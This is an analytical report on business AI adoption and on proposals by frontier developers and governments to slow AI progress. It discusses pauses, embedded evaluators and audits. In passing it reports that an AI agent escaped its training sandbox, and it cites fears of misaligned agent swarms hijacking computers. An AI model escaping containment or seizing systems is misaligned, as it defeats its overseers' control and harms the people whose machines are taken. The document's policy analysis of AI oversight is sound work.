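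Company size explains part of the gap. Most American businesses are small, and the largest are more likely to use AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Who answers the survey also matters, since executives may know about uses of AI that other staff don't. A weakness of the Census survey is its response rate of only about 10%, although some 117,000 businesses responded.

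The trend is also hard to interpret because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now asks whether a business uses AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the old question, adoption grew by 68% from a low level in the year to September 2025 (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

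These figures don't suggest that American business as a whole is panicking. About four in five firms were not using AI in the spring of 2026, and Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of those using it did so in three or fewer functions. Highfill and Samuels's *AI Expectations and Outcomes* found that adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their predictions. According to TechInformed, just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Fear of missing out may still be common among large companies, since their leaders make up much of the respondents to surveys like Cisco's.

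Adoption can also begin with workers rather than anxious executives. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. In some firms, workers had evidently started using it before their employer formally adopted it.

### Why useful AI might not raise profits

Chief executives surveyed by IBM reported that only a quarter of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return and that 16% had spread across the whole company. AI spending can still be profitable at that success rate, because a few successes can pay for many failures. If a company spends $1 million on each of eight projects, and two return $5 million each while the rest return nothing, it makes $2 million overall. A project can also make a profit but fall short of an optimistic forecast.

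It is harder to explain why so few companies see a benefit overall. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Yet the share who said their organisation was expanding AI across its operations had risen from 38% to 44%. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years.

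Individuals are much more positive. In McKinsey's survey, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. They may be overestimating the gain, or their employers may not have found a good use for the time they save. Some savings are fairly concrete, though. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools.

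Competition could also keep the benefits of AI from showing up in profits. Suppose two delivery companies each earn $10 million a year. If only one adopts AI, it cuts prices, wins customers and earns $12 million, while the other earns $7 million. If both adopt it, both cut prices and earn $9 million each after paying for the software. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each company earns more by adopting AI whatever the other does, so both adopt it and both earn less than before. A survey would show that AI had not increased profits, even though it worked, customers paid less, and both companies were right to fear falling behind.

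### Learning or wishful thinking

Supporters of early adoption often regard poor returns as part of learning to use AI. They expect a "J-curve", in which results get worse before they get better, because a company has to train staff and reorganise its work before it sees much benefit. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found this pattern in the profitability of large listed American companies that had built AI deeply into their operations.

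This supports the hopeful interpretation, but not conclusively. The study found little effect on productivity, where the gains from learning should appear. The later recovery may also partly reflect which companies persisted, since those that lost money and gave up might never become deep users.

Sceptics think companies have adopted AI faster than its value justifies, and that executives keep expecting gains soon. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, though most had seen no effect in the previous three. That forecast is less than half a percentage point a year, which is too modest to fairly call hype.

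Many companies have kept spending on AI despite weak returns. *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns* (Mousicos, 2025) describes a report by the advisory firm Teneo, which found that chief executives would continue to invest heavily despite patchy results. The Information's *Businesses Still Don't See AI Returns, Consulting Exec Says* quotes an executive at the consulting firm EY who hadn't met any clients who wanted to slow their AI spending, although EY thought businesses had yet to see substantial gains. This fits either interpretation, since a patient investor at the bottom of a J-curve and a manager afraid to stop before her rivals would both keep spending.

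### Do companies copy their rivals?

Companies in an industry may adopt AI at about the same time because they are copying each other, as theories of herding describe, or because they are all responding to the same new product. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by giving a randomly chosen group of companies information about their competitors. Any later difference between that group and the rest is probably due to the information.

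Three recent experiments took this approach: *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025), *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025), and *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | Companies | What some of them learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cullen and colleagues** | About 3,000 in Italy | How many competitors used AI and robotics | 6.7 points more planned to adopt robotics, with no clear effect on AI |
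| **Menkhoff** | A large sample in Germany | Documented productivity gains from AI, or how common it was in their industry | Stronger belief in AI's potential, and more adoption a year later where the person answering had high decision authority |
| **Baumann and colleagues** | 3,316 in 12 EU countries | How many similar companies had invested in AI, at home and in Germany, France and Italy | Planned share of investment going to AI rose from 8.33% to 10.13% |

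Baumann and colleagues first asked companies to guess what share of similar businesses had invested in AI. On average they guessed 14 percentage points too low for their own country and 7 points too low for Germany, France and Italy. At least in Europe, companies seem to underestimate how many of their rivals have invested, which is evidence against the idea that hype makes companies imagine everyone else is ahead of them. Telling them the truth makes them plan to spend about a fifth more on AI.

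News about companies at home had the stronger effect. For each percentage point increase in the share of domestic competitors they expected to invest in AI, companies planned to raise the share of their own investment going to AI by 0.57 points. Companies' beliefs about firms in the three largest EU economies made no clear difference.

The Italian experiment by Cullen and colleagues found no clear effect on whether companies planned to adopt AI. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the main result from Baumann and colleagues, which was about how much companies would spend. Baumann and colleagues also found no clear effect on whether companies planned to spend anything at all. In their experiment, 78% of the companies that had received no information already planned to spend something on AI. Similarly, about half of the Italian companies already expected to adopt it by 2027, according to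 the UCLA Anderson Review. Rivals may therefore influence how much companies spend on AI more than whether they spend anything.

### Why fear and learning look alike

A company may follow its rivals out of fear or because it takes their choices as evidence. If a hotel manager hears that most nearby hotels use AI to set their prices, she may buy the software because she worries about losing guests or because she concludes that it must work.

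Comparing markets with more and less competition can help separate these motives, because a monopolist can learn from companies elsewhere but has no rival to fear. Baumann and colleagues found that beliefs about domestic competitors had about twice as strong an effect in markets where sales were spread among many companies as in those dominated by a few (0.80 against 0.42). Small companies also responded about twice as strongly as large ones. Both results suggest that fear of rivals matters, although the estimates for small companies and for less concentrated markets were statistically weak.

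The Italian results for robotics suggest the opposite. The effect was somewhat larger in markets dominated by a few companies, though the difference could be due to chance. The UCLA Anderson Review interpreted the experiment as showing that fear of falling behind was a strong motive. Cullen and colleagues more cautiously concluded that learning must play some part, because even companies facing little competition responded to the information.

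Menkhoff found signs that both evidence and fear of rivals motivate companies in Germany. After learning how common AI was in their industry, companies that already used it cut their prices, perhaps because they expected tougher competition. Companies that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business, which is hard to explain if the news mainly frightened them. They may have taken other companies' use of AI as evidence that it could help them too.

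Managers could also copy only the rivals that outperform them. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) uses a computer simulation in which a few early adopters could set off a wave of adoption when companies copied more successful neighbours, but not when they copied the majority. The simulation doesn't use data from real companies, so it shows only that this kind of copying could spread a technology.

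Copying successful companies can be a mistake, even though it seems more evidence-based. Bonney and colleagues found that companies using AI more widely tended to perform better commercially, and Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use it. AI may have helped them, but successful companies can also afford more experiments, so a struggling competitor that copies their AI budget may be copying a result of their success rather than a cause.

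### Whether hurried companies skip safeguards

Fear of rivals would be more worrying if it made companies careless. Half of the chief executives IBM surveyed said the pace of recent investment had left their companies with disconnected, piecemeal technology. This is fairly direct evidence that haste causes problems, but it doesn't show that companies neglected safeguards.

*AI Rollback* (2026) describes a survey by the company CambrianEdge.ai in which 62% of organisations had no defined process for reviewing work produced by AI. Some may have been in too much of a hurry to create one, while others may have used AI only for tasks that seemed too trivial to need review.

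Cisco's figures are weak evidence that companies that adopt AI quickly also adopt it carefully. Among the 13% of companies it considers most prepared for AI, 62% had fully brought their AI uses into their security and governance systems, compared with 28% of companies worldwide. But Cisco includes governance in its measure of readiness, so the most prepared companies are bound to score well on it. Early adopters also may not have rushed, since they may have had years to plan, while late adopters trying to catch up have more reason to cut corners.

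### Second thoughts in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, some companies seemed to be reconsidering. Moore (2026), in *Top economist warns AI is giving 'zero financial payoff' to many firms*, reported an economist's warning that "mainstream corporate America is pulling back" on AI spending. In November, Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reported that more than half of firms had abandoned AI projects because their goals were unclear. In June, CambrianEdge.ai had put the share of organisations that had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives much lower, at 18%.

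Even the higher figure does not necessarily mean that companies are giving up on AI. If every project has a 10% chance of being abandoned, 52% of companies with seven projects will abandon at least one (1 − 0.9⁷). A company that never cancels a project may be more worrying, since it might be continuing failed projects for fear of seeming behind the times.

*AI Rollback* reports that 69% of businesses use AI and that more than 80% see no meaningful improvement in productivity. Both figures match those Yotzov and colleagues published a few months earlier, so the two sources may not be independent evidence.

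Most respondents to McKinsey's survey expected their organisations to increase AI investment over the following year, although about 20% said operating costs had limited their use of AI. McKinsey finished collecting answers in early June, so the survey would have missed a retreat that began in the autumn. Companies can also cancel many projects and still spend more overall, by moving money from the failures to the few that work.

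### Data that could decide

Surveys of companies' plans can't show whether the companies follow through. Cullen and colleagues hope to link their survey to tax and customs records, which could show whether companies that learned about their rivals went on to buy more robots. Researchers could study AI adoption the same way, using records of software purchases.

Researchers could separate fear from learning by giving companies information about AI use at similar businesses that aren't competitors. A dentist in Lyon could learn from dentists in Marseille but has little reason to fear losing patients to them. If she responded as strongly to news about them as to news about other dentists in Lyon, learning alone could explain her behaviour. Baumann and colleagues' comparison with foreign companies can't settle this, because a foreign company is usually both a weaker competitor and a less useful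 example.

Another group of managers could learn that their rivals had adopted AI and gained nothing from it. A sensible manager should then become less eager to buy it, whether she had feared those rivals or hoped to learn from them. If companies still adopted AI just as often, that would be much better evidence of irrational FOMO than any survey has produced so far.

Large companies could test the returns by introducing AI in a random half of their branches and in the rest two years later. If the J-curve is real, the first branches should do worse at the start and then overtake the others. Executives' forecasts are a rougher test, but they can be checked sooner. In IBM's survey, 85% expected their investments in AI for efficiency and cost savings to have paid off by 2027. If most are still waiting for a return at the end of that year, it will be harder to explain their losses as part of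 learning to use AI.

To find out whether fear weakens safeguards, researchers would need to ask managers, before they buy AI, why they want it, because few will admit afterwards that they acted out of fear. A year later, researchers could compare the safeguards at companies that feared their rivals with the safeguards at companies that had seen evidence of gains.

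## Whether competing developers and governments can agree to slow down

Companies that build AI, like some that buy it, may be willing to slow down if their rivals do. In autumn 2026, the leaders of several frontier developers called for a slower pace. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each temporarily held back some of their own work, but the shared limits they wanted were still proposals.

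### From a September essay to a White House accord

Calls for a slower pace had been growing since the summer. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 1,134 staff at OpenAI and rival companies made one in July. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described a similar plea from OpenAI.

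Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

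Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but he did not promise to slow down alone. He wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones as well.

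Other company leaders soon backed him, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, responded favourably. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected, as did President Trump, who worried about China.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an AI agent escaped the isolated environment in which it was training. The company didn't wait for a rival to do the same, and Constantin quotes it as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI had its own reasons to fix its containment, so the pause is better evidence that a developer will stop to repair a known fault than that it will slow down for everyone's benefit.

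On 29 September, while that pause was still in force, Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. Amodei later wrote that the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

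A company could do all of this and still improve its models as fast as it liked. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that ignores it risks embarrassment but no fine. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented this as a virtue, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gave a more critical summary: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

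### The November proposals

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on how capable models may become (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026), he believes that the companies want to slow down, but that if one did so alone, it would give control of the technology to whoever carried on.

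To agree on a limit, developers and governments would need a common measure. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. As a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) before seeing it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4.

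OpenAI published its perplexity scores over time, and Anthropic later shared information about its own. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, objected that perplexity doesn't track a model's full range of abilities and that companies can game it. A limit on perplexity might also push companies towards post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to do things like write software or use tools. A company could then stay at the limit while its models became much more capable. Kaplan would compare progress on several measures, which would be harder to game but would give companies more to argue about.

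Both companies made larger proposals on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it.
- Embedded evaluators would have access to every frontier developer.
- A "waiting period" would stop a developer from using a much more capable model to improve future ones, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
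- The government could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. It would try out its own 14-day waiting period.

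On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and his co-author, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Hassabis backed the global pact that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham had proposed.

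| | Done or promised alone | Proposed for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Embedded evaluators, a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, a delay of at least six weeks to one training run | A 60–90-day waiting period, power for the government to block models, agreed limits on pace |
| **OpenAI** | An 11-day pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, publication of its perplexity scores | Limits on capability, with proof of safeguards before each threshold |

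Each company did much less alone than it proposed for everyone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much Anthropic's measures would delay powerful AI. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept the rule throughout the period of fastest progress. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime.

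These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. Even so, a headline about a six-week delay could lead readers to greatly overestimate how much the delay slows frontier AI progress. The delay might still make the delayed model safer, which was its stated purpose.

### When slowing down pays

In the earlier assurance game, slowing is worth 4*q* to a developer and racing is worth 2 + *q*, where *q* is its estimate of the chance that its rival will slow. A developer therefore does better by slowing only if *q* is above two-thirds.

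A developer's public support for a slowdown may not raise *q* by much. A developer that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival slows and only 2 if its rival races, so it too would like its rival to believe that a slowdown is coming. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about assurance games in 1990. Altman's support for Amodei's essay would be more informative if a company planning to race could not easily have said the same thing.

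Having several rivals makes the problem harder. Suppose a developer has four, and slowing is worthwhile only if all of them slow. If each independently has an 80% chance of slowing, the chance that all four do is just 41%. Each would need a chance of about 90% for the combined chance to reach two-thirds. On these assumptions, Zuckerberg's objection could matter more than the support of everyone who agreed with Amodei. But a company some way behind the leaders might not undermine a slowdown until it caught up, and rivals' choices are seldom independent. If they all expected to move together, a 67% chance of slowing would again be enough.

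Developers can also take smaller steps. A company that slows for two weeks and sees nobody follow can speed up again, so slowing alone might be worth 1 to it instead of 0. Slowing is then worth 1 + 3*q*, which beats racing at any *q* above one-half. This is a reason to take Anthropic's 14-day experiment more seriously than its direct effect would suggest, since a rival could match it at little risk. The experiment works only if others can see whether the company keeps to it and somebody follows.

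### What audits, disclosure and law could add

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together if they find any. The paper describes four versions of this scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, appoint a single auditor and all pause if it found dangerous capabilities in any of their models, or be legally required to test and pause.

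If only the company with the dangerous model has to stop, its rivals would overtake it, so it has a strong reason not to find the danger. If every company has to stop, it loses less and may be more willing to report what it finds. It might still hide a bad result to avoid any pause, so an outside auditor would be useful.

Embedded evaluators would need to be fairly reliable to change a developer's choice. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an even chance that a rival is keeping a promise to slow down, and the rival's evaluators then report no violations. If evaluators would report no violations 90% of the time at a company keeping its promise, but only 30% of the time at one secretly racing, the chance that the rival is slowing rises to 75% (0.45 ÷ 0.60), and slowing becomes the better choice for Anthropic. If they would instead miss half of all secret racing, the chance rises only to 64%,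 which isn't enough to make slowing the better choice. On these numbers, evaluators must catch more than 55% of secret racing for a clean report to change Anthropic's choice.

Embedded evaluators would have to examine more than finished products, because a developer can use a model in its own research without releasing it. Amodei wants them to examine both how companies train models and the resulting models. Lifland supports embedded evaluators but would rather cap the computing power a company may spend on AI research than block models that seem too dangerous. He thinks disputes about whether a model is safe enough are unavoidable, given the state of the science. Evaluators could probably check a computing cap with less dispute, since they could count chips.

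Published scores could help in a similar way. If two developers measured perplexity on the same secret passages, each would notice a sudden improvement by the other. A steady score would be weaker reassurance, for the reasons Kaplan gave.

A law could make racing less profitable, which information alone cannot do. Suppose a developer that races faces an expected fine of *E*, allowing for the chance that it isn't caught. Racing is then worth 2 + *q* − *E*, and slowing is better whenever *q* is above (2 − *E*)/3. An expected fine of 0.5 lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-half. If the expected fine is above 2, a developer should slow whatever it thinks its rivals will do. Each developer also knows that its rivals face the same fine, so *q* should rise.

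The accord includes no fine, so its audits could affect *q* but not *E*. Competition law may also hinder stronger private agreements, because it usually forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. *Coordinated Pausing* names this as an important obstacle, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A government that opposed new AI laws could still help considerably by telling developers which safety agreements it would allow.

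### When trust would not be enough

All of this assumes that racing alone is worth only 3. If it is worth *T* instead, the expected value of racing is *Tq* + 2(1 − *q*), and slowing is better only if *q* is above 2/(6 − *T*).

| Value of racing alone (*T*) | Confidence needed before slowing pays |
|---|---|
| **3** | 67% |
| **3.5** | 80% |
| **3.9** | 95% |
| **4** | Never better than racing, even at 100% |
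| **5** | Racing is better at any level of confidence |

Above 4 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the developers would race unless a fine or some other penalty changed the payoffs.

Recursive self-improvement raises *T* by making a permanent lead more likely and lowers it by making a loss of control more likely. A developer's choice may therefore depend on how much it trusts its own safety work. Amodei thinks that "with the right choices" companies can make the risks of AI very small. If he also thought Anthropic could make those choices while racing alone, his optimism would make a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

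The November statements fit an assurance game better. A company that would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it should prefer a careful joint approach to a reckless victory. But OpenAI could sincerely hold this preference and still expect to keep control if it raced alone. Investors could also change the payoffs if they expected the first company to make huge profits and the rest to make little.

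OpenAI and Anthropic have both made short unilateral pauses, although in the simple payoff tables slowing alone is always worse than racing. Either the pauses had benefits of their own, such as better security, or they were too brief to do the companies much harm. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma could pause for either reason, so the pauses don't show which game the companies are in.

### Who gains from a slowdown

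David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules written in their favour. Compliance costs already tend to favour large firms, and a leading developer might also welcome a rule that preserved its lead.

Whether a slowdown would preserve the leading developer's advantage depends on its design. If the leading model scores 100 on some capability scale and its nearest rival scores 80, a cap of 110 lets the rival catch up, so the leader gives up much of its advantage. A rule that nobody may advance by more than 10 points a year preserves the gap of 20. OpenAI's thresholds would work more like the cap, while Amodei's waiting period, which he calls a speed limit, may work more like the annual rule. Sacks's suspicion therefore has some basis,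 although a leader would also give up the chance to pull further ahead.

According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want obeying it to protect a developer from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the companies in charge of the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect only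 because the government can impose serious penalties.

The November essay partly answers him, because its proposal would let the government block both the training and the release of a model. OpenAI likewise says society must decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Until a law passes, though, the companies will keep making these decisions themselves.

Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record. It announced its training delay 11 days later, too late to reduce the amount it raised. But Amodei had already said in September that he wanted the industry to slow down, which might have put off some investors. A warning that AI is dangerously powerful could also attract investors, so the timing doesn't show much either way.

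Developers' sincerity may matter less than both sides suppose. A developer that cares only about profit would keep to a slowdown if the penalties were large enough, and one that truly fears a catastrophe would still race if it were convinced that its rivals would. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's "race to the top", the strategy of staying near the front so that rivals copy its safety practices. He thinks this also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even the best safety practices so far are badly inadequate.

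Some critics would say that nobody has offered to slow down. Downes (2026) argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that OpenAI's "evolving limits" are a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if someone independent decides when each limit moves, since a developer with poor safeguards would have to wait. But as Constantin notes, the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and Downes would be right if OpenAI alone judged that.

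### Washington and Beijing

An American slowdown could last only a limited time unless China took part. During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei applauded the reporting channel. Yet by 2 October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

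The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China called in its account for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

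None of these steps would show either government whether the other was slowing down. A hotline would carry news of an accident only after it happened, and only if the country responsible decided to call. It could build some trust over time. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents, for example, came years before the one on the safety of nuclear plants. But a government that wanted to be two-thirds confident that China or the United States was slowing down would need inspections, or some reliable way to track how both countries use their advanced chips.

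Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far the United States should go before it has that confidence. Amodei would seek cooperation with China while keeping controls on chip exports, and he thinks America's lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. By Sacks's estimate, that lead was six to nine months in June. If Lifland's forecasts are right and China didn't slow down at all, the 60–90-day waiting period would shorten the lead by 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. The United States could stay ahead after one such wait, but probably not after a second.

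Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

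His plan depends on China treating a pause as a reason to negotiate rather than a chance to catch up. No government has tried it, so there is little evidence of how China would respond. A short pause with a fixed end would test this at fairly low risk, since Chinese developers could gain only a few weeks from it, but it would also be a weak signal for the same reason.

### Conduct that would show the commitments bind

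In September Anthropic said it would admit embedded evaluators, and by the end of November they had started work. This was the simplest of its promises, and keeping it doesn't yet show what happens when the evaluators object to something the company badly wants to do. If they published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic and it changed its plans as a result, rivals would have a much better reason to trust the evaluators' reports, but if it ended their access instead, the arrangement would have failed.

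Delays would be more convincing if companies said in advance what would end them. Outsiders can tell from "at least six weeks" when training might restart, but not what Anthropic must fix first. A developer could publish a list of tests and promise not to resume until outside evaluators confirmed it had passed them. That promise would be hardest to keep if the developer was still failing the tests when a competitor released a better model.

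OpenAI's 2018 charter shows why the conditions matter. In it, the company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The charter left OpenAI to judge when this applied, and the company kept competing as its rivals' models improved. A promise like this can't reassure a rival, because no outsider can show that the company has broken it.

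Without waiting for a law, each developer could deposit a large sum with a third party and lose it if evaluators found that it had broken an agreed limit. In the game above, if the deposit were worth 4 and evaluators caught half of all violations, a developer that broke the limit would have an expected loss of 2. That would remove the advantage of racing, even for a developer sure that its rival would race. Competition authorities would probably have to approve the arrangement first. If a company still refused to join after they approved it, its rivals would have some evidence about its intentions.

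Companies' political actions are easier to check. Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits, is also a donor to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light national regulation. These positions can be consistent, since someone could favour a few strict limits on superintelligence and few rules on everything else. But if a bill with compulsory tests and real penalties came close to passing, the network would have to support it, oppose it or stay out of the debate. The bill would also test Anthropic, which could back it in public while its lobbyists worked to weaken the waiting period.

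Each government would need to be able to check that the other was keeping a binding commitment. They could start by letting each other's experts inspect a single large data centre, or by reporting every training run above an agreed size. Either country could still cheat at an undeclared site, but it would have to keep more people quiet and hide more electricity use than it does now.
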